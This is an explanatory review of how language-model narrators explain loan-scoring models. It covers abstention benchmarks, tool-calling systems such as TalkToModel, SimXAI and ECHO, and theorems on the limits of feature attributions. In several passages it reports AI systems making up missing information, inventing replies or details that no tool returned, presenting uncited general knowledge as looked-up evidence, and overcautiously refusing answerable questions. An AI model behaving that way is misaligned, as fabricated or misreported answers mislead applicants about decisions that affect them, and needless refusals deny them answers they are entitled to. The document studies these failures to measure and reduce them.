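All of these designs rely on a language model at some point, so it matters how such models usually handle questions they can't answer. *AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) tested 20 models, including GPT-4o, o1 and Gemini 1.5 Pro, on more than 35,000 unanswerable questions from 20 datasets. One example is how much of a drug to give a dog at 5 mg per kilogram when the dog's weight isn't given. The benchmark counts caveats and partial answers as abstention, so a narrator that marked where its evidence ended would get credit.

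Abstention ranged from almost perfect on one set of questions with no known answer to almost none on a set of medical cases with missing details. Larger models were hardly better than smaller ones. Two models further trained to reason step by step abstained 24% less on average than their original versions and often made up the missing information. A system prompt describing when not to answer helped without causing many unnecessary refusals.

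*AGENTABSTAIN* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) is a newer test of 17 tool-using models on 263 pairs of tasks in 42 simulated software environments. The tasks in each pair differ in one detail, such as a missing parameter or a failed tool, so that the model should carry out one and decline or ask for clarification on the other. A model that always acts or always refuses gets no pair fully right.

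| Model | Acted when it should | Abstained when it should | Got both tasks in a pair right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 90.5% | 65.4% | 59.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 76.5% | 79.0% | 59.4% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 91.7% | 43.6% | 39.7% |
| Average of all 17 models | 80.6% | 59.1% | 45.7% |

Models that were better at carrying out tasks were not reliably better at declining them. Newer Claude and Gemini models abstained correctly more often than their predecessors, but the GPT-5 and DeepSeek families got worse at abstaining as they got better at carrying out tasks. The newest models tested date from the first half of 2026.

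Neither benchmark tests questions about model explanations. The closest part of AbstentionBench is a set of questions whose context lacks a key detail, and models varied widely on these. The closest tasks in AgentAbstain are requests for information that change nothing in the environment. Models abstained correctly on 61.8% of those that called for it. They did best at recognizing that they lacked a suitable tool, getting both tasks right in 67% of such pairs, and worst at handling conflicting evidence, at 28%. This gives some reason to hope that a narrator with an explicit list of what it can and can't look up would decline more reliably than one left to judge for itself, though nobody has tested that on these benchmarks.

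### The question that remains unanswered

The applicant asked a reasonable question and still doesn't know what would happen at 40. Xuan and colleagues concede that disclosing scope corrects a misreading but leaves the person's original need unmet. A narrator that had one explanation and could only decline questions outside it would decline often, since most of the queries in their online study were out of scope. That share may be higher than in ordinary use, because the study required people to ask at least five questions about each sample applicant. Still, people who keep hearing "I can't tell you that" may well take their questions to a chatbot that will guess.

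Defenders of declining can reply that a guess doesn't meet the applicant's need either, and hides that it doesn't. An applicant told "probably enough" knows no more about the scorer than one told "I don't know," but has less reason to call the bank. This defence works best when the refusal includes what information is missing and who might have it. If nobody at the bank will respond to a request for that information, the applicant gains little beyond an honest answer.

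Refusals can also be mistaken. When Wagner told models to check questions for false assumptions, they disputed both sound and flawed questions. An overcautious narrator might decline to answer "What income would get me approved?" even though the counterfactual contains an answer. Developers therefore need to test a narrator both on questions it should answer and on those it shouldn't, as AgentAbstain does with its pairs.

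Declining also doesn't supply the information an explanation lacks. If a bank gives its narrator only an attribution, the narrator can be honest but can't tell applicants how to get approved. Some questions may be unanswerable, such as why the designers included income, if nobody recorded the reason. But finding the score at 40 takes only one more run of the scorer, so a narrator that can request that run has no good reason to answer "I don't know."

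## The case for running a further analysis

A bank runs its scorer on every application, so running it once more to answer "What if I earned 40?" takes little extra computation. On this third view of the narrator's job, a follow-up question is a request for new evidence, and the narrator should get it.

Running a further analysis settles the case of the two banks with identical explanations but different income thresholds. A language model that can run both scorers at an income of 40 thousand gets an approval from one and a refusal from the other. The model's confidence matters much less, because the answer comes from the scorer. Bank staff can also repeat the run to check the number, which they couldn't do with a guess.

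### From the question to the result

The usual technique is tool calling. Developers give a language model a list of functions, with a description of what each one does and which inputs ("arguments") it needs. The language model picks a function and writes out the arguments, ordinary software runs it, and the language model puts the output into words. The applicant's question takes five steps, and each can go wrong:

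| Step | For "What if I earned 40?" | A possible mistake |
|---|---|---|
| Interpret the question | The same application with an income of 40 thousand | Reading it as 40 thousand more |
| Choose a tool | The function that predicts the score for a changed input | Choosing the counterfactual function, which returns the line about 50 again |
| Fill in the arguments | This application, income, 40 thousand | Entering 40 when the scorer expects 40,000 |
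| Run the tool | The scorer returns a new score | Running a newer scorer than the one that made the decision |
| Report the result | The new score and the approval threshold | Adding that 43 thousand would probably be enough |

If the scorer returns 38, the narrator can reply, "With an income of 40 thousand and everything else in your application the same, you would have scored 38. Approval requires 45, so the bank would still have refused." The reply repeats the income used in the calculation, so the applicant can notice if the narrator misunderstood the question.

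If the applicant then asks about 45 thousand, the narrator can run the scorer again. Repeated runs at different incomes trace the applicant's ICE curve for income and, if the steps are small enough, show roughly where approval begins.

### TalkToModel

Researchers built systems of this kind before language models could call tools reliably. *Explaining Machine Learning Models with Interactive Natural Language Conversations Using TalkToModel* (Slack, Krishna and colleagues, 2022) describes one that later developers often use as a benchmark. In TalkToModel, a language model translates the user's question into a small programming language. For the loan applicant, the translation would use `filter` to select the application, `change` to set its income to 40, and `predict` to run the scorer. The software then puts the result into a prewritten template, so the language model doesn't write the answer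 and cannot embellish it.

The translation was the weak point. Developers had to train the language model on thousands of generated examples for each new dataset. The best version produced exactly the right program for 76.8% of test questions about diabetes, but for only 63.5% of those about credit.

Even so, people did well with TalkToModel. Slack and colleagues asked 45 healthcare workers and 13 people with graduate-level training in machine learning to answer ten questions about a diabetes model, five with TalkToModel and five with a point-and-click dashboard. The healthcare workers got 91.8% of the questions they completed right with TalkToModel and 66.1% with the dashboard. The machine-learning group got 100% right with TalkToModel and 62.5% with the dashboard. Nearly half of the mistakes with the dashboard came from two questions about the most important features for one patient, which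 took several clicks to answer. The dashboard could answer every question, so the gain came from making existing analyses easier to reach.

Slack and colleagues also checked TalkToModel against the XAI Question Bank and found an operation for 30 of its 31 core questions, after leaving out social and organizational ones. This is a generous standard, because an operation may not fully answer the question. The operation for "Why is this instance given this prediction?" returns a feature attribution, so an applicant who wants to know why the scorer uses income at all would only get the −10 again.

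### SimXAI

*SimXAI* (2026) replaces TalkToModel's translator and templates with a single language model, a version of Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters that was already good at calling tools. Developers can put it in front of explanation methods they already have, without training it on their dataset. They only need to connect it to 11 functions, which follow the question bank's categories. The examples on the right apply them to the loan:

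| What the function returns | A question it could answer |
|---|---|
| The prediction for one case | What did I score? |
| Reasons for one prediction | Why did I score 20? |
| Reasons why another outcome did not occur | Why didn't the bank approve me? |
| Changes that would reach a target outcome | What would get me approved? |
| Changes that would keep the outcome the same | How far could my income fall before an approval became a refusal? |
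| Predictions for changed inputs | What if I earned 40? |
| An explanation of the model's overall behavior | Which features usually matter most? |
| A measure of performance | How often is the scorer right? |
| Information about the data | What data did the bank train the scorer on? |
| Information about the model | What kind of model is it? |
| The meaning of the output | What does a score of 20 mean? |

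If an argument is missing, SimXAI first looks for it earlier in the conversation and then asks the user.

The developers tested whether the language model chose the right function, and it did for 86% of 462 single questions and 88% of 26 questions in short conversations. In long conversations, it chose correctly for 92.5% of 40 questions about a sentiment model and 96% of 31 questions about a heart rate model. The developers suggest that the extra context helped, but the questions may also have been easier. GPT-5.1 wrote the long conversations and had the list of 11 functions when writing some of them. These scores cover only the choice of function, so they give little idea of how often SimXAI would enter the wrong income.

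A second test measured whether SimXAI's replies were faithful to tool output, meaning that they contained only what the tool returned. The researchers wrote correct tool outputs by hand for 71 questions and checked the replies against them. They judged 93.6% of the replies about sentiment and 91.5% of those about heart rate to be faithful. Roughly one reply in 14 therefore contained something the output didn't support, even though the output was correct.

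A good answer needs both the right function and a faithful report. If the two kinds of error are independent, SimXAI would get both right for about 80% of single questions (0.86 × 0.93) and 87% or 88% of questions in long conversations. This is a rough estimate, since a wrong function doesn't always produce a misleading answer. Still, these rates are close to the 80% threshold that applies when a wrong answer does four times as much harm as a right one does good. Tool calling makes a good answer possible, but the narrator can still make enough mistakes to do harm. A stronger language model would probably make fewer.

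In the third test, 30 lay people each used both TalkToModel and SimXAI to answer nine multiple-choice questions about a diabetes model. The two systems had the same predictive model and explanation methods.

| Measure | TalkToModel | SimXAI |
|---|---|---|
| Correct, leaving out "unable to answer" | 59.0% | 92.1% |
| Correct, counting "unable to answer" as wrong | 53.3% | 84.1% |
| Turns per correct answer | 2.70 | 1.32 |
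| Average time in the chat | 7.4 minutes | 5.8 minutes |

The improvement is large however it is counted, and 80% of the participants preferred SimXAI. One example shows where the improvement comes from. A user asked what would happen if a patient's glucose were 50, and then asked, "What if it was 105?" TalkToModel kept glucose at 50, set the patient's body mass index to 105, and reported that the patient was likely to have diabetes. That prediction was correct for those values, but the user had asked about glucose. SimXAI correctly interpreted "it" as glucose and reported that diabetes was still unlikely.

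TalkToModel's 59.0% is far below the 91.8% that healthcare workers achieved with it in the earlier study. The newer study had different participants and, by design, included questions that depend on earlier turns, which TalkToModel handles poorly. The size of SimXAI's lead therefore depends a good deal on how many such questions people ask, and real applicants probably ask many.

### Questions without a tool

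The tools could answer every question in the SimXAI study. The questions covered, for example, the number of features in the dataset, the most important feature for a patient, and the model's prediction at a different glucose level. This was a sensible way to compare two interfaces, but the study doesn't show what people would learn from SimXAI if they asked something its tools couldn't answer.

"Is the model fair?" is one such question. None of the 11 functions compares outcomes between groups, and the performance function takes only the name of a measure, such as accuracy, so it cannot be restricted to a group of people. SimXAI's procedure first determines whether to use a tool. If it doesn't use one, the language model answers from general knowledge. This works well for "What does accuracy mean?", but the procedure has no separate path for a question that needs evidence no tool can provide.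 The language model might decline to answer such a question, but the procedure doesn't require it to, so it may answer from general knowledge without the evidence it needs.

It might also pick the available function closest to the question. If it answered the fairness question with the scorer's overall accuracy, the reply would accurately report a real computation, but the applicant would learn nothing about the scorer's fairness.

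Developers can add a function, and TalkToModel shows how a flexible set of operations helps. One of its test questions is how often a model that predicts reoffending is right about 18-year-old Black people. TalkToModel can answer by filtering the data and computing accuracy. This is one part of a fairness check, although the user has to know which groups and which measure to ask about. The language model should also be able to choose "no suitable tool" for questions that are still not covered, and reply with a scope disclosure.

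### Replanning a lunar rover's route

The answers to some what-if questions are much harder to guess than a loan score. *Large Language Model Explainability for Planning Lunar Rover Trajectories under Uncertainty* (Ho, Adang and colleagues, 2026) describes an assistant for scientists planning a mission like NASA's VIPER, a rover that would look for ice near one of the Moon's poles. In the simulation, the rover has 24 hours to drill at three sites, survey the ground between them and reach an exit point. Its speed depends on the direction of the sun, because low sunlight interferes with its cameras. A planning program simulates many routes and returns the best one it finds.

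The scientists may want to know what would happen if the rover started later, visited an extra point or drilled in a different order. The assistant has eight tools for changing these conditions and rerunning the planner, or for estimating the risk of finishing late. The results can be hard to predict. The original route took 20.15 hours, but when the researchers forced a different drilling order, the new route took 24.45 hours and exceeded the time limit.

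Ho and colleagues tested four versions of the assistant on 115 queries, all using GPT-5.4. Another language model, Claude Opus 4.8, judged whether the replies were faithful to the planner's output and the mission documents. Its judgments matched the researchers' labels 87.8% of the time on a sample of 50 replies.

| Version | Faithful |
|---|---|
| Language model with the query only | 26.7% |
| With instructions to rely on evidence | 56.1% |
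| With instructions and planning tools | 72.6% |
| With instructions, planning tools, and access to documents and data | 90.9% |

The paper's abstract describes the full assistant as "a nearly 65% improvement" over the first version. The difference is 64.2 percentage points, and in relative terms the rate more than tripled. The tools account for only part of the increase, because the first version also lacked the instructions and documents. Adding the instructions raised the rate by 29.4 points, adding the tools by another 16.5, and adding the documents and data by another 18.3. As with Shapley values, these contributions might change if the parts were added in a different order.

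The 56.1% for instructions alone is also less impressive than it looks, because that version chose correctly between answering, asking for clarification and refusing for only 33.7% of queries. Most queries called for an answer, so it may have stayed faithful largely by not giving one. The full assistant chose correctly for 79.1% of queries. It was both more faithful and more willing to answer, as supporters of further analysis hope.

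The full assistant was less reliable at choosing tools. It called all the expected tools with all the expected arguments for only 46.8% of the queries. Ho and colleagues point out that a different tool can sometimes lead to a correct answer. But a reply can be faithful to the output of the wrong analysis, so the 90.9% doesn't mean that nine in ten scientists would get the right answer.

The assistant was consistent when it looked up a fact or ran the planner under new conditions, but it did worse on "how" and "why" questions that didn't call for a new run. When the researchers asked in several ways how the planner weighs the amount of ice against uncertainty about it, the assistant sometimes gave the right formula and sometimes wrongly claimed that uncertainty was only a tiebreaker. The unfaithful replies concerned parts of the planner that the documents didn't explain. A rerun shows what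 the planner does under new conditions, but explaining why it does so requires its code or its designers.

### Leaving the check to the user

One response to such errors is to show people the analysis and let them correct it, as *ECHO* (Vanbrabant, Eerlings and colleagues, 2025) does. ECHO has some general tools, such as one for searching the training data, and creates others automatically from the predictive model's code. Three copies of a language model each propose a sequence of tools, and a further call merges their proposals into one plan. The user can reorder, add or remove steps before running it. If the plan includes a new prediction, ECHO also shows the inputs it will use and prompts the user for any that are missing.

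The loan applicant would benefit from seeing the inputs, because anyone can notice that the income field contains 70 instead of 40. Checking the plan is harder. In one example about heart disease, each of the three copies gave a plausible reason for its plan, but only one plan would have led to a correct answer.

Vanbrabant and colleagues also found that the same correct plan sometimes produced a wrong or unhelpful answer. Their remedy is to keep the user involved so that the language model can try again "until the answer is satisfactory". A data analyst who knows the model may be able to tell a good answer from a bad one, but the loan applicant can't, and may well accept the first reply that says 40 thousand is enough. *SimXAI* criticizes ECHO on the grounds that an answer can be plausible without being correct. Vanbrabant and colleagues planned a user study but had not yet run one, so it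 is unclear how often people catch the errors.

The heart-disease example gives a good reason to run models instead of reasoning about them. ECHO had the complete decision tree and could have worked out that a blood pressure of 110 would change the patient's prediction. It missed this when it read the tree, but found it when the user asked about 110 and it ran the model.

A list of tools can also give a false impression of evidence. ECHO's "Knowledge Retrieval" tool responds to queries like a search engine, but it draws only on a language model's existing knowledge and doesn't search any sources. An applicant who saw this step in a plan might reasonably think ECHO had looked something up.

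A stricter design keeps the language model away from the results. *Explainability Assistant* (Krjutškov, Barbu and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that states what it is about to do and lists the functions it will run. In the version that *Evaluating Conversational Explainability in Healthcare* (Barbu, Krjutškov and Uusküla, 2026) tests, the language model never receives tool output. Fixed templates show the result to the user directly, which also keeps patient data from the company that runs the language model. The language model therefore can't misreport a score of 38 as 48, but it also can't explain the 38 in the applicant's terms or use it to choose a further analysis. The five people with healthcare backgrounds who tried the system saw strengths in both the conversation and a dashboard, and all three who gave interviews wanted a combination of the two.

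### Where tool calls still fail

Language models still often choose the wrong tool, and how often varies a lot between models. Krjutškov and colleagues tested four models on questions about energy use and counted a call as correct only if all of it was right, including arguments such as the case number. Gemini 2.5 Flash got 93% or 94% right, depending on the test set, while GPT-5-mini and Llama 3.3 got between 74% and 79%. A bank would therefore need to test its own narrator with its own functions, and repeat the test whenever it changed the language model.

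A language model may keep trying to use a tool that is missing. Ho and colleagues also ran their assistant with Claude Opus 4.8. In the version without access to documents, Opus repeatedly tried to call the missing document tools, took an average of 170 seconds per query, and eventually made up replies. Even with all the tools, it sometimes added details that no tool had returned. For example, when asked how much time the rover had to spare, it gave 1.4 hours as the contribution of one leg of the route. GPT-5.4 judged only 65.3% of Opus's replies in the full version to be faithful, but that figure is unreliable because GPT-5.4 agreed with the researchers' labels only half the time.

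Further analyses vary in how much computation and time they need. Answering "What if I earned 40?" takes one run of the scorer, while a new attribution can take hundreds. In *Measuring What LLMs Think They Do* (2025), the predictive model is a language model, and computing SHAP values for one loan with 21 features takes about 440 calls to it. At one second per call, the applicant would wait more than seven minutes unless some calls ran in parallel. The rover assistant took 10.8 seconds per query with GPT-5.4, about twice as long as GPT-5.4 without tools. These delays are short compared with the year an applicant could lose to a wrong answer, but a bank might want to prepare slow analyses in advance.

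A failure is hardest to notice when a system faithfully reports misleading output. To answer "How could I get approved?", ECHO looks for a similar person in the data who got the desired outcome. That person might earn 70 thousand and have no debts, even though an income of 50 thousand alone would be enough for this applicant. TalkToModel guards against one version of this problem by computing several feature attributions, slightly changing the features that each one ranks highest, and keeping the attribution whose top features affect the prediction most. But the best available attribution may still be poor. Slack and colleagues warn that making such tools easier to use could give people without technical training a false sense of trust.

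Accurate output can also mislead a user who has already misread the first explanation. In interviews by Xuan and colleagues, a plain tool-calling chatbot did not reliably correct such misreadings, so the researchers added scope disclosures to the tool calls. The run at 40 thousand needs a disclosure that it changes only the income on the application, because someone who really earned 40 thousand might also have different debts or a different job.

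## What would happen with other inputs

Running the scorer again answers "What if I earned 40?". Without another run, a careful narrator might infer that the score would be higher at 40 than at 30, because income lowered the applicant's score by 10 points, an income of 50 thousand would have brought approval, and lenders usually prefer higher incomes. That inference is sound only if the explanation rules out scorers that behave differently.

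### Two models with the same explanation

Suppose that a bank's applicants earn 20, 30, 40 or 50 thousand, that these incomes are equally common, and that the score depends on income alone. The bank might be using either of these models:

| Income (thousands) | Score from model A | Score from model B |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 10 | 40 |
| 30 | 20 | 20 |
| 40 | 30 | 10 |
| 50 | 60 | 50 |
| Average | 30 | 30 |

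The applicant earns 30 and scores 20 with both models. Both models have an average score of 30, so both attributions for income are 20 − 30 = −10. The bank approves at a score of 45, which both models reach only at an income of 50, so both counterfactuals are "approved at 50." The narrator therefore receives the same prediction, attribution and counterfactual whichever model the bank uses. But if the applicant earned 40, the score would rise by 10 with model A and fall by 10 with model B.

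As with the two banks that had different minimum incomes for approval, better reasoning can't supply a fact missing from the narrator's input. Here the narrator can't even infer the direction of the change. If its input included the fact that 50 is the lowest income approved, that would rule out approval at 40, but the applicant could still have moved closer to approval or further from it.

*Rethinking Explainable Machine Learning as Applied Statistics* (Bordt, Raidl and von Luxburg, 2024) treats an explanation as a statistic of a function, much as an average is a statistic of a dataset. Many models can have the same attribution, just as many datasets have the same average. A counterfactual is also only a summary, but it answers a clear question. Bordt and colleagues argue that attributions lack such a clear meaning, because different attribution methods often give very different answers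 about which features matter.

Models trained on real data sometimes behave like model B, which scores people lower for earning 40 than for earning 20. General knowledge about lending therefore can't rule out B, even though no sensible bank would choose to score people that way. Cheon, Friedler and Ustun (2024), in *Feature Responsiveness Scores*, trained a model on a public dataset of borrowers with XGBoost, a common method that combines many small decision trees. One refused applicant had a monthly income of 4,100, and the only change in income that would have led to approval was a cut of at least 581. Another was using 99% of their available credit. The model would have approved this person at 66% but refused them at 55%, although lenders usually prefer applicants who use less of their credit.

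Such cases may well be a minority, so a narrator that always guessed "a higher income would help" might be right more often than not. But the guess would be based on how lending models usually behave, and the −10 would add little information.

### What an attribution can't establish

The two-model example is a small case of a general result by Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*. It applies to attribution methods that meet two conditions. Completeness requires the attributions to add up to the prediction minus the average prediction, which is the property called local accuracy earlier. Linearity concerns models that add up a separate function of each feature:

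$$f(x) = f_1(x_1) + f_2(x_2) + \dots + f_p(x_p)$$

For such a model, a feature's attribution must equal the one it would get if its own function were the whole model. SHAP meets both conditions, as does Integrated Gradients, which adds up the model's slopes along a path from a reference input to the actual one.

The result also requires a rich class of possible models. Roughly, the class must include models that behave in any way of interest near the applicant and follow connected straight-line pieces elsewhere. Neural networks of moderate size qualify. The data used for the average must also include at least one case outside the range of inputs in question.

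Now suppose someone uses the attributions to decide whether a score rises or falls as income increases. Let $p_{\text{rise}}$ be the chance that they correctly answer "rises" for the rising model that is hardest for them, and $p_{\text{fall}}$ the chance that they correctly answer "falls" for the hardest falling model. Bilodeau and colleagues prove that

$$p_{\text{rise}} + p_{\text{fall}} \le 1$$

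Tossing a coin gives a total of 1 (0.5 + 0.5), and so does always answering "rises" (1 + 0). Both methods ignore the attributions, yet no way of reading the attributions can guarantee a better total.

The proof works because an attribution compares the applicant with people who may be very different. One can fix how the model behaves near the applicant and then adjust its behavior far away until the attribution equals any chosen number, so a rising model and a falling model can have the same attribution. In the example, B's score is 20 points lower than A's at an income of 40 and 10 points lower at 50, but 30 points higher at 20. These differences cancel in the average, so the attribution stays at −10.

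Bilodeau and colleagues apply the theorem to two common uses of attributions. One is recourse, which means finding a change that would get a person a better outcome. In a rich class, attributions can't guarantee even the right direction in which to change a feature. The other is the search for spurious features, which a model should ignore but may be using, such as a watermark on an X-ray. An attribution of zero doesn't guarantee that the prediction would stay the same if the feature changed, so the applicant's score might change with a different number of years in the current job, even though that feature's attribution is zero.

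The theorem describes the worst case, so attributions don't necessarily mislead about every model. It also covers only attributions. The narrator in the example has a counterfactual too, and the two-model table shows that even both together can be too little. The theorem doesn't apply to linear models, in which each extra thousand of income adds the same number of points. For a very small change in a feature, the model's slope at the applicant's own values gives a reliable answer even in a rich model class, but SHAP values may not, because they depend on distant cases.

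Bilodeau and colleagues tested whether the problem goes beyond the worst case by training neural networks on five tabular datasets, including one on credit approval, and three image datasets. They changed one feature at a time and checked whether the attributions would have predicted the effect on the network's output. SHAP and Integrated Gradients did about as well as random guessing in almost all the tests. Simpler methods that use only the model's behavior near the case, including LIME, sometimes did much better on the tabular data, but nobody could have known beforehand when they would. The experiments covered only neural networks, and many lenders use other kinds of models.

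### Advice that changes abruptly

Evidence from similar people can mislead a narrator who uses it to answer a question about someone else's inputs, and *Attribution-based Explanations that Provide Recourse Cannot be Robust* (Fokkema, de Heide and van Erven, 2022) shows why. For example, if the bank advised someone who earns 31 thousand to aim for a higher income, the same advice could be wrong for someone who earns 30 thousand.

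An attribution method is recourse sensitive if, whenever a person can make a change that would help enough, its output points toward such a change. It is robust if a tiny change in the person's features never alters the explanation abruptly. For any reasonable way of measuring what the person wants, there is provably some continuous model for which no method has both properties.

The model can be as simple as $f(x) = x^2$. Suppose people want to raise their score by at least 1 and can move $x$ by at most 2 either way. People with $x$ below −0.75 can succeed only by moving left, and people above 0.75 only by moving right. Anyone in between can go either way. A robust explanation must change smoothly from "left" to "right", so it must pass through zero somewhere in the middle, where it gives no direction even though either would work.

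The result also covers counterfactuals, since the difference between the original input and the changed one is a list of feature changes. Ideal counterfactuals always give recourse when it is available, so they can change abruptly when the input changes slightly. "Approved at 50" is still true for the applicant, but it may not hold for another applicant, or for the same applicant after a small change in circumstances. Fokkema and colleagues think recourse should take priority over robustness, and suggest showing people several changes instead of one. The conflict disappears for linear models, and more generally when the inputs that the model accepts form a region without holes or dents.

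### How well language models predict the change

In *Quality Without Usefulness*, Lukassen, Herrmann and colleagues (2026) tested whether language models can use an explanation to predict the effect of changing an input. Their model predicted a French household's weekly electricity use from its use in the previous seven weeks, the time of year and the number of public holidays. For each of 60 weeks, they changed the three features with the largest SHAP values and ran the model again. GPT-4o and DeepSeek-R1 then had to judge whether the new forecast would be more than 5% higher than the original, more than 5% lower, or similar.

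| Way of answering | Correct |
|---|---|
| Choosing among the three answers at random | 33.3% |
| Always answering "higher" | 46.7% |
| Judges with SHAP values | 53.3% |
| Judges with SHAP values and a written narrative | 57.9% |

The difference between the last two rows is not statistically significant (p = .27). This makes sense because a language model wrote the narrative from the same SHAP values, and rewording them adds no information about how the explained model responds to changes. The second row is also a better standard of comparison than the first. The true answer was "higher" in 28 of the 60 weeks, so a judge that ignored all the evidence could have scored 46.7% by always answering "higher". GPT-4o got this score with SHAP values and no narrative, while DeepSeek-R1 got 60%.

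Even the small lead over that standard may not come from the SHAP values. The judges also saw the household's recent use and the time of year, and could apply what they knew about electricity use in winter. The experiment had no version without SHAP values, so it can't show how much they contributed. It was also a harder test than the applicant's question, because three features changed at once and their effects could offset each other. Stronger models might do better, but they couldn't recover facts the explanation leaves out.

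The judges were still confident, giving an average rating of about 4 out of 5 with or without the narrative. In a separate test, they judged how large the forecast's error was. They were about as confident with narratives written for a different week as with the right ones, and neither kind made them significantly more accurate.

Lukassen and colleagues suggest that the narrative didn't help because SHAP values "already encode the directional information" needed for the prediction. The theorem by Bilodeau and colleagues contradicts this as a general claim. A SHAP value shows whether a feature's current value puts the prediction above or below the average, but changing that value may move the prediction either way. The judges' modest scores fit the theorem better than the idea that SHAP values already gave them the direction.

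### What one run settles

One run at an income of 40 tells the two models apart, because A returns 30 and B returns 10.

Questions about a whole range of incomes need more runs. "Does my income make any difference between 30 and 40?" is one example, because the score could be flat at most incomes and jump at a few. Bilodeau and colleagues work out how many random checks it takes to find such a jump if the score can't change too steeply. If each check has a chance $q$ of landing where the change is noticeable, then $n$ checks find it with probability

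$$1 - (1-q)^n$$

If each check has a probability $q$ of 10% of finding the change, 22 checks give a 90% chance of finding it. The number of checks needed grows quickly when several features can change together. In one example with ten features, about 20,000 runs gave an over 90% chance of finding the change. That many runs could be slow for a large model but would be manageable for many credit-scoring models.

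The narrator can also explain the results of repeated model runs instead of an attribution. Cheon and colleagues give each feature a responsiveness score, which is the share of possible changes to that feature alone that would lead to approval. In their invented example, the model refuses an applicant who has three loans. It would approve the applicant with two loans or none, but not with one, so the score for loans is 2/3. Adding a guarantor always leads to approval, so it scores 1. Age scores 0 because the applicant can't choose to change it.

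The score doesn't show how far or in which direction to change a feature, so the applicant with three loans might pay off two and still be refused. A narrator should keep the individual results as well as the share so that it can answer follow-up questions.

### Changing an input and earning more

The run at 40 changes only the income on the application, but the applicant may want to know what would happen after a raise, which could also change other parts of the application.

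Karimi, Schölkopf and Valera (2020), in *Algorithmic Recourse*, give an example with two features. A person has a salary of \$75,000 and a bank balance of \$25,000. The lender adds the salary to five times the balance and requires a total of \$225,000:

$$75{,}000 + 5 \times 25{,}000 = 200{,}000$$

The person is \$25,000 short. One counterfactual is a salary of \$100,000 with the same balance. But suppose that people in this world save 30% of their salary. A raise of only \$10,000 then adds \$3,000 to the balance as well:

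$$85{,}000 + 5 \times 28{,}000 = 225{,}000$$

The counterfactual correctly describes the lender's rule, but someone who took it as advice would aim for a raise two and a half times as large as necessary.

Side effects can also work against a person. The applicant might reach 40 thousand by changing employers, which would reset the years in the current job to zero. The attribution for those years is zero, but a narrator can't dismiss the reset on that basis, because the theorem shows that a zero attribution doesn't guarantee an unchanged score. Running the scorer with both changes would show the effect on the score, but not whether changing employers is how this applicant would reach 40 thousand.

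Karimi and colleagues prove that changing the features listed in a counterfactual is, in general, guaranteed to produce the promised input only if those features have no effect on any others. Otherwise the person would also have to hold the others in place, which may be difficult or impossible. Predicting the result of an action therefore requires a causal model, which describes how a change in one feature affects the rest. *Algorithmic recourse under imperfect causal knowledge*, a follow-up by Karimi, von Kügelgen and colleagues (2020), shows that nobody can guarantee recourse without knowing the true equations behind these effects, which are usually unknown in practice. With partial knowledge, such as which features affect which, one can still look for actions that are likely to succeed.

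An applicant may also gain approval without any improvement in what the bank is trying to predict. According to *Improvement-Focused Causal Recourse (ICR)* (2022), a person who follows a counterfactual may game the predictor. For example, a job applicant may raise their score by adding keywords that are common on qualified people's CVs, without getting any better at the job.

Advice based on an explanation can stop working if many people follow it. *Performative Validity of Recourse Explanations* (König, Fokkema and colleagues, 2025) describes a company that screens applicants for software jobs. Its model has learned that good candidates often have a master's degree in software engineering or a lot of activity on GitHub, a site where programmers share code. The degree makes people more qualified, but the activity is mostly a sign that they already are, and simple tools can fake it. If rejected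 applicants all add fake activity, the company's next model will learn to ignore it and reject them again. König and colleagues find that counterfactual explanations often fail in this way, and recommend advising people to change only causes of the real outcome.

Each reading of the applicant's question therefore needs different evidence:

| What the applicant may mean | What would answer it |
|---|---|
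| The same application with an income of 40 | One run of the scorer |
| Whether any income between 30 and 50 would be enough | Repeated runs |
| My application after I get a raise | Knowledge of what else the raise would change, then a run |
| My next application, a year from now | All of that, and whether the bank will have changed its scorer |

After reporting the score at 40, the narrator could add, "If you changed jobs to earn more, other parts of your application might change too, and this result doesn't cover that." The narrator can use general knowledge to decide which other parts to ask about, then run the scorer on the applicant's actual plan.

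### When the explanation would be enough

The impossibility results leave room for the first view where the narrator knows what kind of model the bank uses. In the loan example, some facts about the scorer would narrow the answer and others would settle it:

| What the narrator also knows | What follows about the score at 40 |
|---|---|
| Nothing | It may be higher or lower than 20 |
| A higher income never lowers the score, and 50 is the lowest income approved | At least 20 and below 45 |
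| The score is a straight line in income, and the average income is 35 | Exactly 40 |
| The score adds up a separate curve for each feature, and another applicant who earns 40 has a known attribution for income | Exactly 30 for model A or 10 for model B |

If the scorer is linear, each thousand of income is worth 2 points, because the applicant earns 5 thousand less than the average and loses 10 points for it. Another 10 thousand would therefore raise the score from 20 to 40. The same calculation gives the wrong score for both A and B, so the narrator would have to know that the scorer is linear rather than assume it.

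It would also need the reference that the attribution method compared the applicant with. If the reference had been a single person earning 40 thousand, the same −10 would mean 1 point per thousand and a score of 30. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) proposes a checklist of such choices for studies to report, including the reference and how the method treats a feature as absent. A bank could give its narrator the same information.

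If a model adds up separate curves, many attributions together can reveal what it would output for other inputs, which a single attribution can't. *From Shapley Values to Generalized Additive Models and back* (2022) proves that SHAP values recover the curves of these models if the features are independent or if the SHAP method treats them as independent. In the example, someone who earns 40 has an attribution of 0 under model A and −20 under model B. The applicant's attribution is −10, so the change is a rise of 10 points under A and a fall of 10 under B, which matches the table of scores. However, the narrator needs this other person's attribution, which the bank has to run the scorer to compute.

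Restricting models to a simple class doesn't always make attributions reliable. Bilodeau and colleagues also studied models of the form $ax^n - x$, where $n$ is a fixed power of at least 2 and only $a$ varies. With $a$ drawn from a standard bell curve, and under a condition on the data used for the average, the sign of the attribution at $x = 1$ did not match the model's local direction for between a quarter and a half of the models.

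Knowing the direction may not help the applicant much either. Lenders in the United States must give refused applicants the main reasons, and many take them from the features with the largest SHAP values. Cheon and colleagues trained a logistic regression, which has a fixed direction for every feature, on home-equity loan data. For 77.3% of refused applicants, changing any one of the top four features could not have led to approval, either because the applicant couldn't change it or because no possible change was large enough.

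For a particular class of models, a proof could settle whether the answer follows from the narrator's input. It does unless two models in the class match on everything the narrator receives but give different outputs at an income of 40. If such a pair exists, any answer the narrator infers is uncertain, but its inferences might still be right often enough to be worth giving.

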